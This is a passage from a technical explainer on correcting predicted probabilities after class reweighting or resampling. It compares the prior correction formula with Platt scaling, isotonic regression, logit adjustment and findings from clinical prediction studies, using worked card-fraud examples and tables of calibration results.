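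A company that weights frauds by 99, grows pure trees and then divides the odds by 99 is therefore correcting for a shift that barely happened. If its raw outputs were already the true posteriors in the four-valued example, the "corrected" probabilities would add up to 16 frauds instead of 1,000.

### Five data sets and four ways to balance them

Liu's experiments can be used to check this. Liu trained a random forest and a boosted ensemble on each of five public data sets and averaged every result over ten random seeds. To compute the expected calibration error, Liu sorted the predictions into ten bins, took the gap between the average prediction and the share of positives in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. The outputs were neither corrected nor recalibrated, except in the last column, where isotonic regression fitted a rising step function to labelled held-out data.

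| Data set | Positives | Untreated | SMOTE | Duplication | Undersampling | Class weights | SMOTE, then isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| German credit | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| Speech sounds | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.013 |
| Census income | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
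| Yeast genes | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.395 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Average | | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.186 | 0.058 | 0.025 |

In the yeast row, negatives outnumber positives 70 to 1, so full balancing by any method should multiply the odds by 70 and ruin the calibration of uncorrected outputs. Undersampling did ruin it, but class weights and duplication raised the error by only 0.001 and 0.002, so their outputs barely reflected the 70-fold shift. On the larger census data, class weights and duplication changed the error more, but still much less than undersampling did.

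Liu attributes the 0.395 error to the tiny training set rather than to undersampling as such. The yeast data contain only 34 positives, so undersampling leaves about 50 training cases. As a control, Liu trained a forest on a balanced random subsample of the same size and got an error of 0.397.

The control doesn't separate the two causes, because its training set was also balanced. Some of the damage must come from having only 50 cases, but a model can be that far off just because its probabilities are for a balanced population. If the outputs were too high in every bin, as Liu's plot suggests, they averaged about 0.41. Dividing the odds of 0.41 by 70 gives 1 percent, close to the true 1.4 percent. Liu didn't try the formula on the undersampled models, so we don't know how much of the 0.395 it would have removed. Even the census data, which keeps about 3,000 cases after undersampling, went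 from 0.022 to 0.123.

### Why the formula fails after SMOTE

Liu applied the prior correction only to boosted trees trained with SMOTE. It raised their average calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, a difference well within chance. On the census data it was clearly harmful, raising the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression cut the average error to 0.026 but lowered AUC from 0.863 to 0.835.

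Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes the features within the positive class, which breaks the assumption behind the formula. An example shows that this is possible. Suppose 10 of the company's frauds share an unusual pattern with 90 legitimate payments, so the true fraud rate for that pattern is 10 percent. Duplication would turn the 10 frauds into 990, and the correction would return 10 percent. If SMOTE instead adds only 490 frauds with this pattern, the corrected probability is 5.3 percent. The other synthetic frauds may fall among payments that no real fraudster makes. If 490 of them fall among 990 such payments, the corrected fraud probability there is 0.5 percent, although the company recorded no fraud among them.

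However, errors like these should go in both directions, and Liu calls the explanation a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that resampling barely changed the boosted trees' probabilities. Full balancing with SMOTE raised their average calibration error only from 0.082 to 0.089. If their raw outputs were still close to those of trees trained on the natural data, dividing the odds by w pushed them too low. On the census data w is about 3.2, so a correct output of 0.5 would become 0.24 and a correct 0.1 would become 0.03. An average error of 0.08 is about what one would expect from changes of that size.

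Another of Liu's experiments favours this second account. Liu varied the number of boosting rounds from 10 to 500 and recorded the calibration error at each end:

| Boosting rounds | Untreated | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.133 |
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.121 |

After 10 boosting rounds, SMOTE had more than doubled the error, as a shift in class proportions should. After 500 rounds, the difference had disappeared. With enough rounds, a boosted model can separate nearly all its training cases, and the number of positives then matters little. If the main problem were that SMOTE alters the features within the class, there would be no obvious reason for the difference to fade with longer training.

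The two accounts may overlap. The census data include categories such as occupation, which Liu coded as columns of zeros and ones. Interpolating between two people with different occupations gives values like 0.4, which no real person has. A tree can learn to recognise these synthetic people and treat them separately, leaving its outputs for real people almost unchanged. In that case, the shift didn't reach the real cases because SMOTE changed the features within the class.

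Applying the formula to the models trained with duplicated cases or class weights would help to show why it fails after SMOTE, since neither treatment alters the features within a class. If the correction failed there too, SMOTE's synthetic cases could not be the only cause. Until someone runs that test, Liu's result is good evidence against using the formula on heavily trained boosted trees after SMOTE, but weaker evidence about why it fails.

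A user can often spot overcorrection by adding up the corrected probabilities on data with natural class proportions. If they total 16 frauds for a month in which investigators eventually find 1,000, the weights did not change the model's outputs. A matching total is weaker evidence, because errors at high and low probabilities can cancel. Phelps and colleagues call a correct total necessary but insufficient for good calibration.

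## Does the correction undo class weights in neural networks?

The correction undoes class weights if training stops near the point where the weighted loss on new data is lowest. If training continues until the network fits every label, the weights can lose most of their effect, as resampling did in Liu's boosted trees. Dividing the odds by w then removes more than the weights added.

### Why a perfect fit weakens the weights

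The formula for class weights describes a model that must give the same output to every case in a group containing both classes. In the earlier example of 100 identical transactions, one of them a fraud, the weight determined that shared output. Real transactions differ in some detail, and a large network can use those details to output nearly 1 for the fraud and nearly 0 for the rest. The weighted loss on the fraud, −99 log s, approaches zero as s approaches 1, just as the unweighted loss −log s does, so the weight no longer changes which output is best.

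Suppose there is one feature x, with a fraud at x = 1 and a legitimate payment at x = −1, and the model's logit is ax + b. Training keeps increasing the slope a, because a steeper line always lowers the loss. If the fraud has a weight of 99, b settles where the two cases pull equally hard:

99 e^−(a + b) = e^−(a − b), so b = ½ ln 99 ≈ 2.3

The output is 0.5 at x = −2.3/a, where a is the slope. As the slope increases from 5 to 50, this boundary moves from −0.46, well towards the legitimate payment, to −0.046, close to the boundary at zero that unweighted training would give.

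The correction subtracts ln 99, or 4.6, from every logit, which changes b from 2.3 to −2.3. Halfway between the two payments, the output is 0.5 after unweighted training, 0.91 after weighted training, and 0.09 after the correction. The correction removes twice the shift that the weight caused at that point.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, 5,000 of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated every setting with nine random starting points.

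Early in training, the class weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most weightings the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same class weights but different random starts agreed 78 percent of the time. The first figure is slightly inflated by comparison because it uses majority votes over the nine starts, but the choice of class weight mattered no more than the random start.

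If a photograph of a cat is certainly a cat, the true posterior is always 0 or 1, and weights should not change the ideal output. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5 percent of the training labels in each class. An image of a cat then has a 5 percent chance of being labelled "dog". With a weight of 256 on dogs, the ideal predicted probability of "dog" for that image is 0.93, so a network at the optimum would label every image a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the flipped labels too.

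When Byrd and Lipton undersampled one class, by contrast, the networks assigned noticeably more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The same problem could arise when someone discards legitimate payments and weights the remaining ones by 99, which should give w = 1. If the network fits its training data perfectly, the effect of the weights can fade while the effect of the missing cases stays.

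They saw the same fading when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Under the more extreme weights, the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train BERT on a new task for 3 or 4. A network trained for the usual number of epochs may therefore still show much of the weighting's effect.

Byrd and Lipton examined predicted labels rather than probabilities, and they did not test the prior correction. Their results show that the formula's premise can fail, but they don't show how far off the corrected probabilities would be.

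### What later theory explains

The theoretical explanation starts from linear classifiers on separable data, which a straight boundary can divide without error. On such data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest cases on each side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights can't change this limit. Giving a case a weight of 99 is the same as repeating it 99 times, and repeating a case doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary.

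Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for any bounded weights. They extended it to a class of neural networks, for which the margin approaches its maximum whatever the weights. The weights affect only how fast training approaches the limit. For linear classifiers, their bound on the distance from the limit shrinks like 1 / log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound takes the square of the number of steps, for example 100 million instead of 10,000. This fits the slow fading in the experiments, so training of a real network can stop when the weights still have their full effect, no effect, or anything in between.

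If the data are not separable, the weights do affect the final solution. This is usually the case for logistic regression with few features, and it can also happen when someone retrains only the last layer of a network on plenty of data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how best to choose the weights in that setting.

To study early training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare digits by step 150, but it couldn't tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four digits at a similar rate and did well by step 70.

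They then analysed a simplified model with squared error in which the network can choose any internal representation for each training case. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, learning the last distinction takes √R times as long as learning the first. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, it takes at most √2 times as long. For R = 99, the ratio is about 10 without weights and 1.3 with them. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so in this model the factor that would undo the weights depends on when training stops.

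### Do regularisation and early stopping restore the formula?

Anything that stops the network's parameters from growing without limit should preserve some effect of the class weights. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large parameters and did not preserve the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also preserved some of it, but they could not identify why.

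The evidence for L2 is mixed. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the benefit when classifying two kinds of CIFAR-10 image, but found none when the classes were imbalanced, which is when people most often use weights.

Even where L2 works, it creates a problem for the correction. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the strength of the penalty to get the right effect from a given weight. With a weight of 99 and a moderate penalty, the output odds may be 30 times too high, or 60, and no formula gives the factor the correction needs.

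Wang and colleagues suggest changing the loss instead. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as a case moves to the correct side of the boundary. They prove that with a loss that falls more slowly, at a polynomial rate, the weights still affect a linear model even when it fits every case. In their analysis with rare negatives and a balanced test population, the right weight is the cube of the imbalance, so if one class is 10 times larger than the other, the weight should be about 1,000. They tested accuracy but not probabilities. The scores from such a loss are not log-odds, so subtracting ln w from them would not give a posterior probability.

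They also compared early stopping with training to a perfect fit, using 4,000 cat and 400 dog photographs and a set of portraits with unequal groups. Stopping at the best weighted validation accuracy improved weighted cross-entropy on both datasets. Early stopping is also the usual way to avoid overconfident probabilities, so it is the most practical setting in which to expect the formula to work.

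### A test where the formula worked

Caplin and colleagues treat class weights as a known distortion of the outputs that can be inverted. If β₁ is the positive class's share of the total weight and a is the raw output, their corrected score is

(1 − β₁)a / (β₁ + (1 − 2β₁)a)

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − β₁ and writing w for β₁ / (1 − β₁) gives a / (a + w(1 − a)), which is the prior correction.

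If someone mistakes β₁ for the sampling rate β and puts 0.99 into the undersampling formula, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.899 instead of 0.083. They might then conclude that the weights had little effect.

The correction can work even when the model is imperfect. Caplin and colleagues call scores loss-calibrated if changing any score to a different value, for all the cases that share it, would not lower the weighted loss. They prove that the corrected scores are calibrated if and only if the raw scores are loss-calibrated. A network that has memorised its training labels is usually not loss-calibrated on new data, because making its extreme scores less extreme would lower the loss.

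They tested the formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2 percent of which were labelled as pneumonia. They trained networks with β₁ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, sorted the images into ten groups by score, and compared each group's average score with its pneumonia rate. Only the unweighted networks (β₁ = 0.5) were calibrated before correction. The weighted networks' scores were far too high but lay close to the theoretical curve, and the correction brought them close to the true rates.

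Their training procedure suited the formula. They stopped each network according to its validation loss and averaged the scores of 80 networks for every image, and they say the averaging probably explains the good calibration. A single network might be less well calibrated. They show calibration in plots on logarithmic scales and give no numerical calibration error. Fewer than 2 percent of the images show pneumonia, so if the images are split into tenths, no tenth can have a pneumonia rate above 20 percent. The test therefore gives little evidence about calibration at high probabilities.

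### Weighted training against adjusting afterwards

Autor and colleagues, three of whom wrote the pneumonia paper, ran the comparison mentioned earlier. They trained some networks with class weights and others without, then applied the correction in reverse to the outputs of the unweighted networks to put both sets of outputs on the same scale.

For the X-rays, they used 91,324 images with one label each, a 121-layer network and 40 epochs. For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One class had 99 times the weight of every other, except in one X-ray comparison that used inverse-frequency weights. They scaled the weights so that a network that had learned only the class proportions would start with the same expected loss either way. They trained every version five times and took the best result on the test data from each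 run.

The table shows the averages. Classification utility counts correct labels according to their class weight, so higher values are better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
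| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted networks had a lower weighted loss than the best network trained with weights. The differences in utility are small because many changes in probability don't change the predicted label.

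The effect of the weights had not faded here, since weighted training still beat the unweighted networks without the conversion, and for pneumonia the best results came within the first ten epochs. But the weighted networks made worse predictions.

The gap may be smaller for a two-class problem like card fraud. In earlier work that treated pneumonia as a two-class problem, three of the same researchers found statistically significant but small effects. They suggest that the harm from weighting grows with the number of classes.

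### How weights change what the network learns

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights reduce how much the loss falls when the network learns to tell cases apart. Suppose half the patients have a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and half have a 90 percent chance. Learning to tell the two groups apart lowers the ordinary cross-entropy by 53 percent, from 0.69 to 0.33. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, the best output for a network that can't yet tell them apart is 0.99 for everyone, and learning the difference lowers the weighted loss by only 31 percent. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so a flatter loss gives it a weaker signal for learning the difference.

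Multiplying all the class weights by a constant would not help, because an engineer would have to lower the learning rate in proportion to keep training stable.

Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can have the opposite effect when probabilities are extreme, as they mostly are for rare classes. Suppose the card company's network starts by giving every payment the base rate and then learns to produce the four values in the earlier table. This lowers the ordinary loss by 53 percent, and it lowers the loss that gives frauds a weight of 99 by 70 percent.

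Their explanation should therefore hold best when the emphasised class is common. The X-ray results don't follow that pattern. The gap was smallest for infiltration, the most common of the four diseases at 10.5 percent of the training images, and largest for pneumonia, the rarest at 0.3 percent.

Noise is another possible explanation for the gap on the rare diseases. About 190 of the training images showed pneumonia, and the network trained on 16 images at a time, so roughly one batch in 20 contained a pneumonia case, which then dominated the update. Autor and colleagues reject a related argument, that unweighted estimates are more precise, because it implies that the unadjusted outputs should also have won. But the unadjusted outputs estimate a different quantity, so their poor score doesn't rule out noise. Miscalibration may also account for part of the gap, because the comparison didn't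 recalibrate the weighted networks' outputs.

Whatever the cause, the correction can't recover information that the network never extracted from the image. If a weighted network gives 0.99 to both groups of patients in the example, the correction assigns both groups 50 percent, just as it assigned 8.3 percent to both kinds of payment that the company's model couldn't tell apart.

### Logit adjustment: the same shift in the other direction

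Researchers who work on long-tailed data, which have a few very common classes and many rare ones, often want a classifier that does equally well on every class. They measure the balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, train on the natural data without weights, then subtract the logarithm of each class's training share from its logit. This subtraction is the Saerens formula with equal target shares.

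For the card company, the adjustment subtracts ln 0.01 from the fraud logit and ln 0.99 from the legitimate one, which raises the log-odds of fraud by 4.6. A payment with a true fraud probability of 8.3 percent then gets an output of 90 percent. The prior correction does the reverse to a balanced model's output. If a network's code includes logit adjustment, its outputs are therefore probabilities for a population with equal classes, and undoing the adjustment gives probabilities for the actual population.

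Menon and colleagues also build the shift into the loss. During training, they add the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to its logit before the softmax, and at test time they leave that term out. The network's logits then correspond to a balanced population, and adding the term back gives the true posteriors. *ELM* (2022) describes the same method as a margin of log(P(y′) / P(y)), which requires the logit of a rare class y to exceed that of a common class y′ by a larger amount during training.

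Like the prior correction, adjusting after training requires a model calibrated on the training distribution, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class proportions a network has learned can differ from the class frequencies in its training data, and calculates the learned proportions from the network's predicted probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues similarly replaced the training share τ with the model's average output.

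Wang and colleagues warn that an additive shift built into the loss fades as the network comes to fit the training data perfectly, as class weights do, unless regularisation or early stopping is used, because adding a constant to a logit has nearly the same effect on an exponential loss as multiplying the loss by a weight. But in their experiment on images of cats and dogs, a carefully tuned logit-adjusted loss matched their polynomial loss in accuracy even after the network had fitted every training image.

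## Is it better to fit a calibrator, or not to reweight at all?

Training on reweighted or resampled data can inflate a model's odds by anything from almost nothing to the full factor w, and the model may also have unrelated errors. A calibrator can be fitted without knowing the factor, because it uses labelled held-out cases to estimate how often cases at each output level are positive. However, this uses up labelled positives, which are scarce. The other option, which Elkan recommends, is to train on the data as given, so that there is no shift to remove.

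### Four ways to fit the curve

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the raw output as its only feature:

logit(p) = a + bq

John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. Since q is a probability, many people convert it to a logit before fitting:

logit(p) = a + b logit(q)

Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach published in 2017, gives each end of the scale its own coefficient:

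logit(p) = a ln q − b ln(1 − q) + c

If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling on the logit. If they differ, the curve can correct predictions near 1 more strongly than predictions near 0.

Isotonic regression fits the step function with the smallest squared error among those that never decrease. The algorithm sorts the held-out cases by raw output and starts with each case's label as its estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until none is out of order. Labels of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The method is weak when there are few positives. If the highest-ranked held-out payment is a fraud, as in this example, every later payment with an output that high gets a fraud probability of 1.

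An earlier, cruder version is the binning method of Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. They sorted the cases by naive Bayes score, split them into ten equal groups, and used the share of positives in each group as the probability estimate.

### Natural proportions and the price in positives

A calibrator reproduces the frequencies in the data it is fitted to. If the card company fitted one to a balanced held-out set, the calibrator would leave a raw output of 0.9 unchanged. The held-out data must therefore have natural class proportions, or the company must apply the prior correction afterwards, which still requires knowing w.

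The held-out cases should also be ones the model has not trained on. A network or forest that has memorised its training labels gives its training cases outputs near 0 or 1, and a calibrator fitted to those cases would learn that such extreme outputs are nearly always right. Zadrozny and Elkan recommend splitting the training set for this reason, but make an exception for naive Bayes.

If the company sets aside 30 percent of its record, it gives up 300 of its 1,000 frauds. How far those 300 go depends on how many parameters the calibrator has. Suppose the company fixes the slope of logit Platt scaling at 1 and estimates only the intercept. The standard error is then one divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the held-out payments. With the four-valued classifier, that sum is about 0.68 for each held-out fraud:

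- With 300 frauds, the standard error is 0.07, so the corrected odds will usually be within 15 percent of the best constant correction.
- With 30 frauds, it is 0.22, and the odds can easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Holding out data to fit a calibrator also leaves less for training the model. In a control experiment, Liu trained tree ensembles on 70 percent of the usual data, and their AUC fell by 0.011. Cross-validation reduces this loss. The company can train five models, each on four fifths of the record, and fit the calibrator to each model's outputs on the fifth it has not seen.

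### Why ordinary Platt scaling can't repair a perfect model

Platt scaling is popular after undersampling, although Platt designed it for something else. Phelps and colleagues proved two theorems about when it works.

The first theorem concerns a model that is perfect on its undersampled data, so that its output is exactly q. The odds form of the correction gives the true posterior:

logit(p) = logit(q) − ln w

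Ordinary Platt scaling can produce only log-odds of the form a + bq, which is a straight line in q. The correct log-odds, logit(q) − ln w, follow a curve that rises without limit as q approaches 1. A line can cross this curve at three points at most, so no choice of a and b can match it over a range of outputs.

To show how large the error can be, the table gives the maximum-likelihood fit of ordinary Platt scaling to all 100,000 of the company's payments in the four-valued example.

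| Raw output q | True posterior | Ordinary Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The fitted probabilities add up to the correct 1,000 frauds, so checking the total would not reveal a problem. But the fitted curve reaches only 31 percent at q = 1, so no payment can get a higher probability. Logit Platt scaling fits all four rows exactly, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −4.6.

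### When ordinary Platt scaling is right

The second theorem concerns a model whose outputs are too close to 0.5 in a particular way. Call the model's actual output s, and let q still be the output that would be right for the undersampled data. Suppose the two have a sigmoid relationship:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

with constants k and m. Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(q) = k(s − m). Putting this into the correction gives

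logit(p) = ks − km − ln w

This is a straight line in s, so ordinary Platt scaling with a slope of k and an intercept of −km − ln w returns the true posterior.

For example, let k = 10, m = 0.5 and w = 99. A payment that should get 0.9 on the undersampled data gets 0.72. Dividing the odds of 0.72 by 99 gives a probability of 2.5 percent, but the Platt line gives log-odds of 7.2 − 5 − 4.6 = −2.4, or 8.3 percent, which is correct. By the theorem, ordinary Platt scaling can therefore correct the model's own error and the undersampling in one step, provided that the error has this shape. Phelps and colleagues note that boosted trees and random forests tend to push probabilities towards 0.5, but we can't expect their error to follow a perfect sigmoid.

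### A simulation with known probabilities

Phelps and colleagues then compared the methods on simulated data. They didn't train any classifiers. They generated cases with known probabilities, worked out what a perfect model would return after undersampling to near balance, and distorted those outputs in three ways:

- Outputs too close to 0.5 follow the sigmoid relationship above, with k = 10 and m = 0.5.
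- Outputs that are too extreme follow the reverse relationship, which turns a correct 0.9 into 0.98.
- Noisy outputs have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale.

The table shows the root mean squared error of the final probabilities, multiplied by 10,000, so 100 means one percentage point. On average, 2.08 percent of cases were positive, and the calibrators learned from 100,000 cases, or about 2,080 positives. Two of the methods use a generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces logistic regression's straight line with a smooth fitted curve.

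| Method | Perfect model | Too close to 0.5 | Too extreme | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | 0 | 130.10 | 569.12 | 54.06 |
| Ordinary Platt scaling | 31.09 | 2.05 | 75.23 | 58.88 |
| Logit Platt scaling | 2.05 | 11.26 | 31.09 | 50.95 |
| Ordinary Platt with GAM | 12.25 | 5.80 | 32.42 | 52.34 |
| Logit Platt with GAM | 5.80 | 11.53 | 12.25 | 51.40 |
| Isotonic regression | 42.49 | 42.49 | 42.49 | 64.23 |

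If the model is perfect, no calibrator can beat the formula, but logit Platt scaling is almost as good, with an error of 0.02 percentage points. If the model's outputs are too extreme, the formula's error is 5.7 percentage points, more than twice the average probability. The best calibrator reduces that error to 0.12 points.

Some numbers appear more than once because some combinations of model and calibrator are equivalent. The logit of a too-extreme output is a linear function of the perfect output, so logit Platt scaling on the extreme model gives the same fit as ordinary Platt scaling on the perfect one. Isotonic regression gives the same results for the first three models because it uses only the order of the outputs, which those models share.

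The noisy column may be the most realistic, and in it the formula's error is 54.06, close to the best calibrator's 50.95. Most of the remaining error is noise that no calibration curve can remove. With ten times as many calibration cases, logit Platt scaling still had an error of 51.04.

The flexible methods became less accurate than the simpler ones when there were fewer positives. When 0.22 percent of cases were positive, the same 100,000 cases contained about 220 positives. On the noisy model, the error was then 6.20 for the formula and 6.08 for logit Platt scaling, compared with 9.62 for the logit GAM and 9.97 for isotonic regression.

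The two systematic distortions are severe, and Phelps and colleagues chose them for illustration, so we can't infer from the figure of 569 how often real models go that wrong. In their one real test, which was milder, they trained a small neural network to recognise a type of forest from 38,500 records, 7 percent of them positive, after discarding nine tenths of the negatives. Total log loss on the test data was 493 for logit Platt scaling, 500 for the formula, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for ordinary Platt scaling. Training had stopped early, as the formula requires.

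On nine direct-marketing datasets, Buckinx and Coussement (2011) found that a fitted non-linear mapping gave better calibration than simple rescaling for the new class proportions.

### How held-out data can test the formula

Logit Platt scaling contains the prior correction as the special case b = 1 and a = −ln w. Beta calibration also contains it, with a = b = 1 and c = −ln w. Before choosing between the correction and a calibrator, the company can therefore fit the two Platt parameters on held-out data and check whether b is near 1 and a is near −4.6.

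If they don't, the estimates indicate what went wrong:

- A slope near 1 with an intercept of −3 means that training multiplied the odds by only about 20 instead of 99.
- A slope near 1 with an intercept near 0 means that the weights left no trace in the outputs, as can happen in a forest with pure leaves.
- A slope of 0.83 with an intercept of −4.6 is what the earlier example of a model with logits 20 percent too large would give.

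For a formal test, the company can calculate the log-likelihood of the held-out labels under the formula and under the fitted line. If the formula is right, twice the difference exceeds 9.2 only about 1 percent of the time. With 30 held-out frauds, the test would miss a fairly large error, so passing it is only weak evidence that the formula is right.

The test also doesn't cover later changes. If the fraud rate halves after the company fits the calibrator, the company must still correct for that change with the formula or refit the calibrator.

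### What the clinical studies found

Researchers in medical statistics have studied most closely whether to alter the data at all. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 scenarios for logistic regression, varying the number of training cases (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of positives (30, 10 or 1 percent). In each scenario they ran 2,000 repetitions, fitted models to the original data and to data altered by undersampling, duplication or SMOTE, and tested them on 100,000 new cases.

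Resampling never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. Resampling also made the probabilities far too high, as measured by the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to every logit to make the predictions right on average. The median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03 for models trained on the original data. After resampling, it was −4.5 or lower with 1 percent positives, −2.1 or lower with 10 percent, and −0.7 or lower with 30 percent.

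These numbers are close to what the prior correction predicts. Full balancing should shift the intercept by −ln w, which is −4.6, −2.2 and −0.85 for the three shares. Much of the harm therefore comes from this known shift, which one subtraction removes. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original data, the median intercept returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left about 25 positives and 25 negatives for 24 predictors.

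Refitting the intercept doesn't correct the slope. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent duplication, made the predictions too extreme, and so did undersampling followed by ordinary logistic regression.

They also tested the usual argument for balancing, that it finds more of the positives. In data on 3,369 women with tumours, 20 percent of which were malignant, a model trained on the original data caught 31 percent of the cancers at a cut-off of 0.5 and cleared 96 percent of the benign tumours. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, gave much the same results as resampling, with these methods catching 69 to 75 percent of the cancers and clearing 74 to 78 percent of the benign tumours. Every method had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80.

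*Tipping the Balance* extends the comparison to ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight kinds of model. Undersampling lowered the AUC by 0.004, duplication by 0.002 and SMOTE by 0.01, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The study didn't apply the prior correction, but its calibration intercepts can be used to check how much of the miscalibration the formula would remove. The table compares the intercepts of four of its models with −ln w, calculated from the class proportions.

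| Task and model | −ln w | Untreated | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Diabetes survey, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

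The formula predicts the shift to within 0.1 for four of the study's five logistic regressions, whichever way the data were balanced. In the fifth, even the untreated model needed a shift of −3.3. Undersampling also produces nearly the full shift in all four rows. Duplication and SMOTE fall short of it in the last row, where dividing the odds by w would make them roughly 8 times too low after duplication and 14 times too low after SMOTE. This agrees with Liu's results on boosted trees.

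### Do flexible models benefit from balancing?

Resampling can do little to improve logistic regression, so more flexible models are the harder test. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models, combining each of six learning algorithms with four kinds of resampling and a control. The comparison covered 18 scenarios with 2,000 simulated datasets each, and the share of positives was 50, 20 or 2 percent.

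On average, no model trained on resampled data was better calibrated than the untreated models. Discrimination depended on the algorithm. With 2 percent positives, 8 predictors and about 1,800 training cases, the median AUC was:

| Algorithm | Untreated | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 |

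Undersampling helped the two algorithms that had done worst without it, but neither did better than a logistic regression on the original data. The simulated classes had bell-shaped distributions, which suit logistic regression, so flexible models might gain more on data with a more complicated boundary between classes.

Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration often could not restore the calibration that resampling had damaged, but they adjusted only the intercept. In the scenario above, the calibration slope of XGBoost, ideally 1, was 0.84 without treatment, 0.25 after duplication and 0.22 after SMOTE. Adjusting the intercept can't correct the slope. Logit Platt scaling fits both, so their result is evidence against correcting by a constant rather than against fitted calibrators. Even with intercept-only recalibration, the Brier scores of all the models became comparable, and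 a few undersampled support vector machines and forests ended slightly better calibrated than the untreated ones.

Random forests trained on duplicated cases were an exception. They often stayed well calibrated without any correction. The reason is unclear, but it may be that copies barely change a tree with very small leaves. The exception didn't hold in the real example, which predicted deaths among 34,098 intensive-care patients. Every resampled model there overestimated the risk, and the random forest trained without resampling had the best AUC.

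In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues applied a formula derived from the resampling to the models' outputs. In two simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

These studies give a different reason for not resampling than their titles suggest. After undersampling, or after any balancing of a logistic regression, the user can correct most of the damage to the probabilities. But balancing rarely improves the ranking, so the extra step is rarely worthwhile, and fitting a calibrator uses positives that the model could have learned from.

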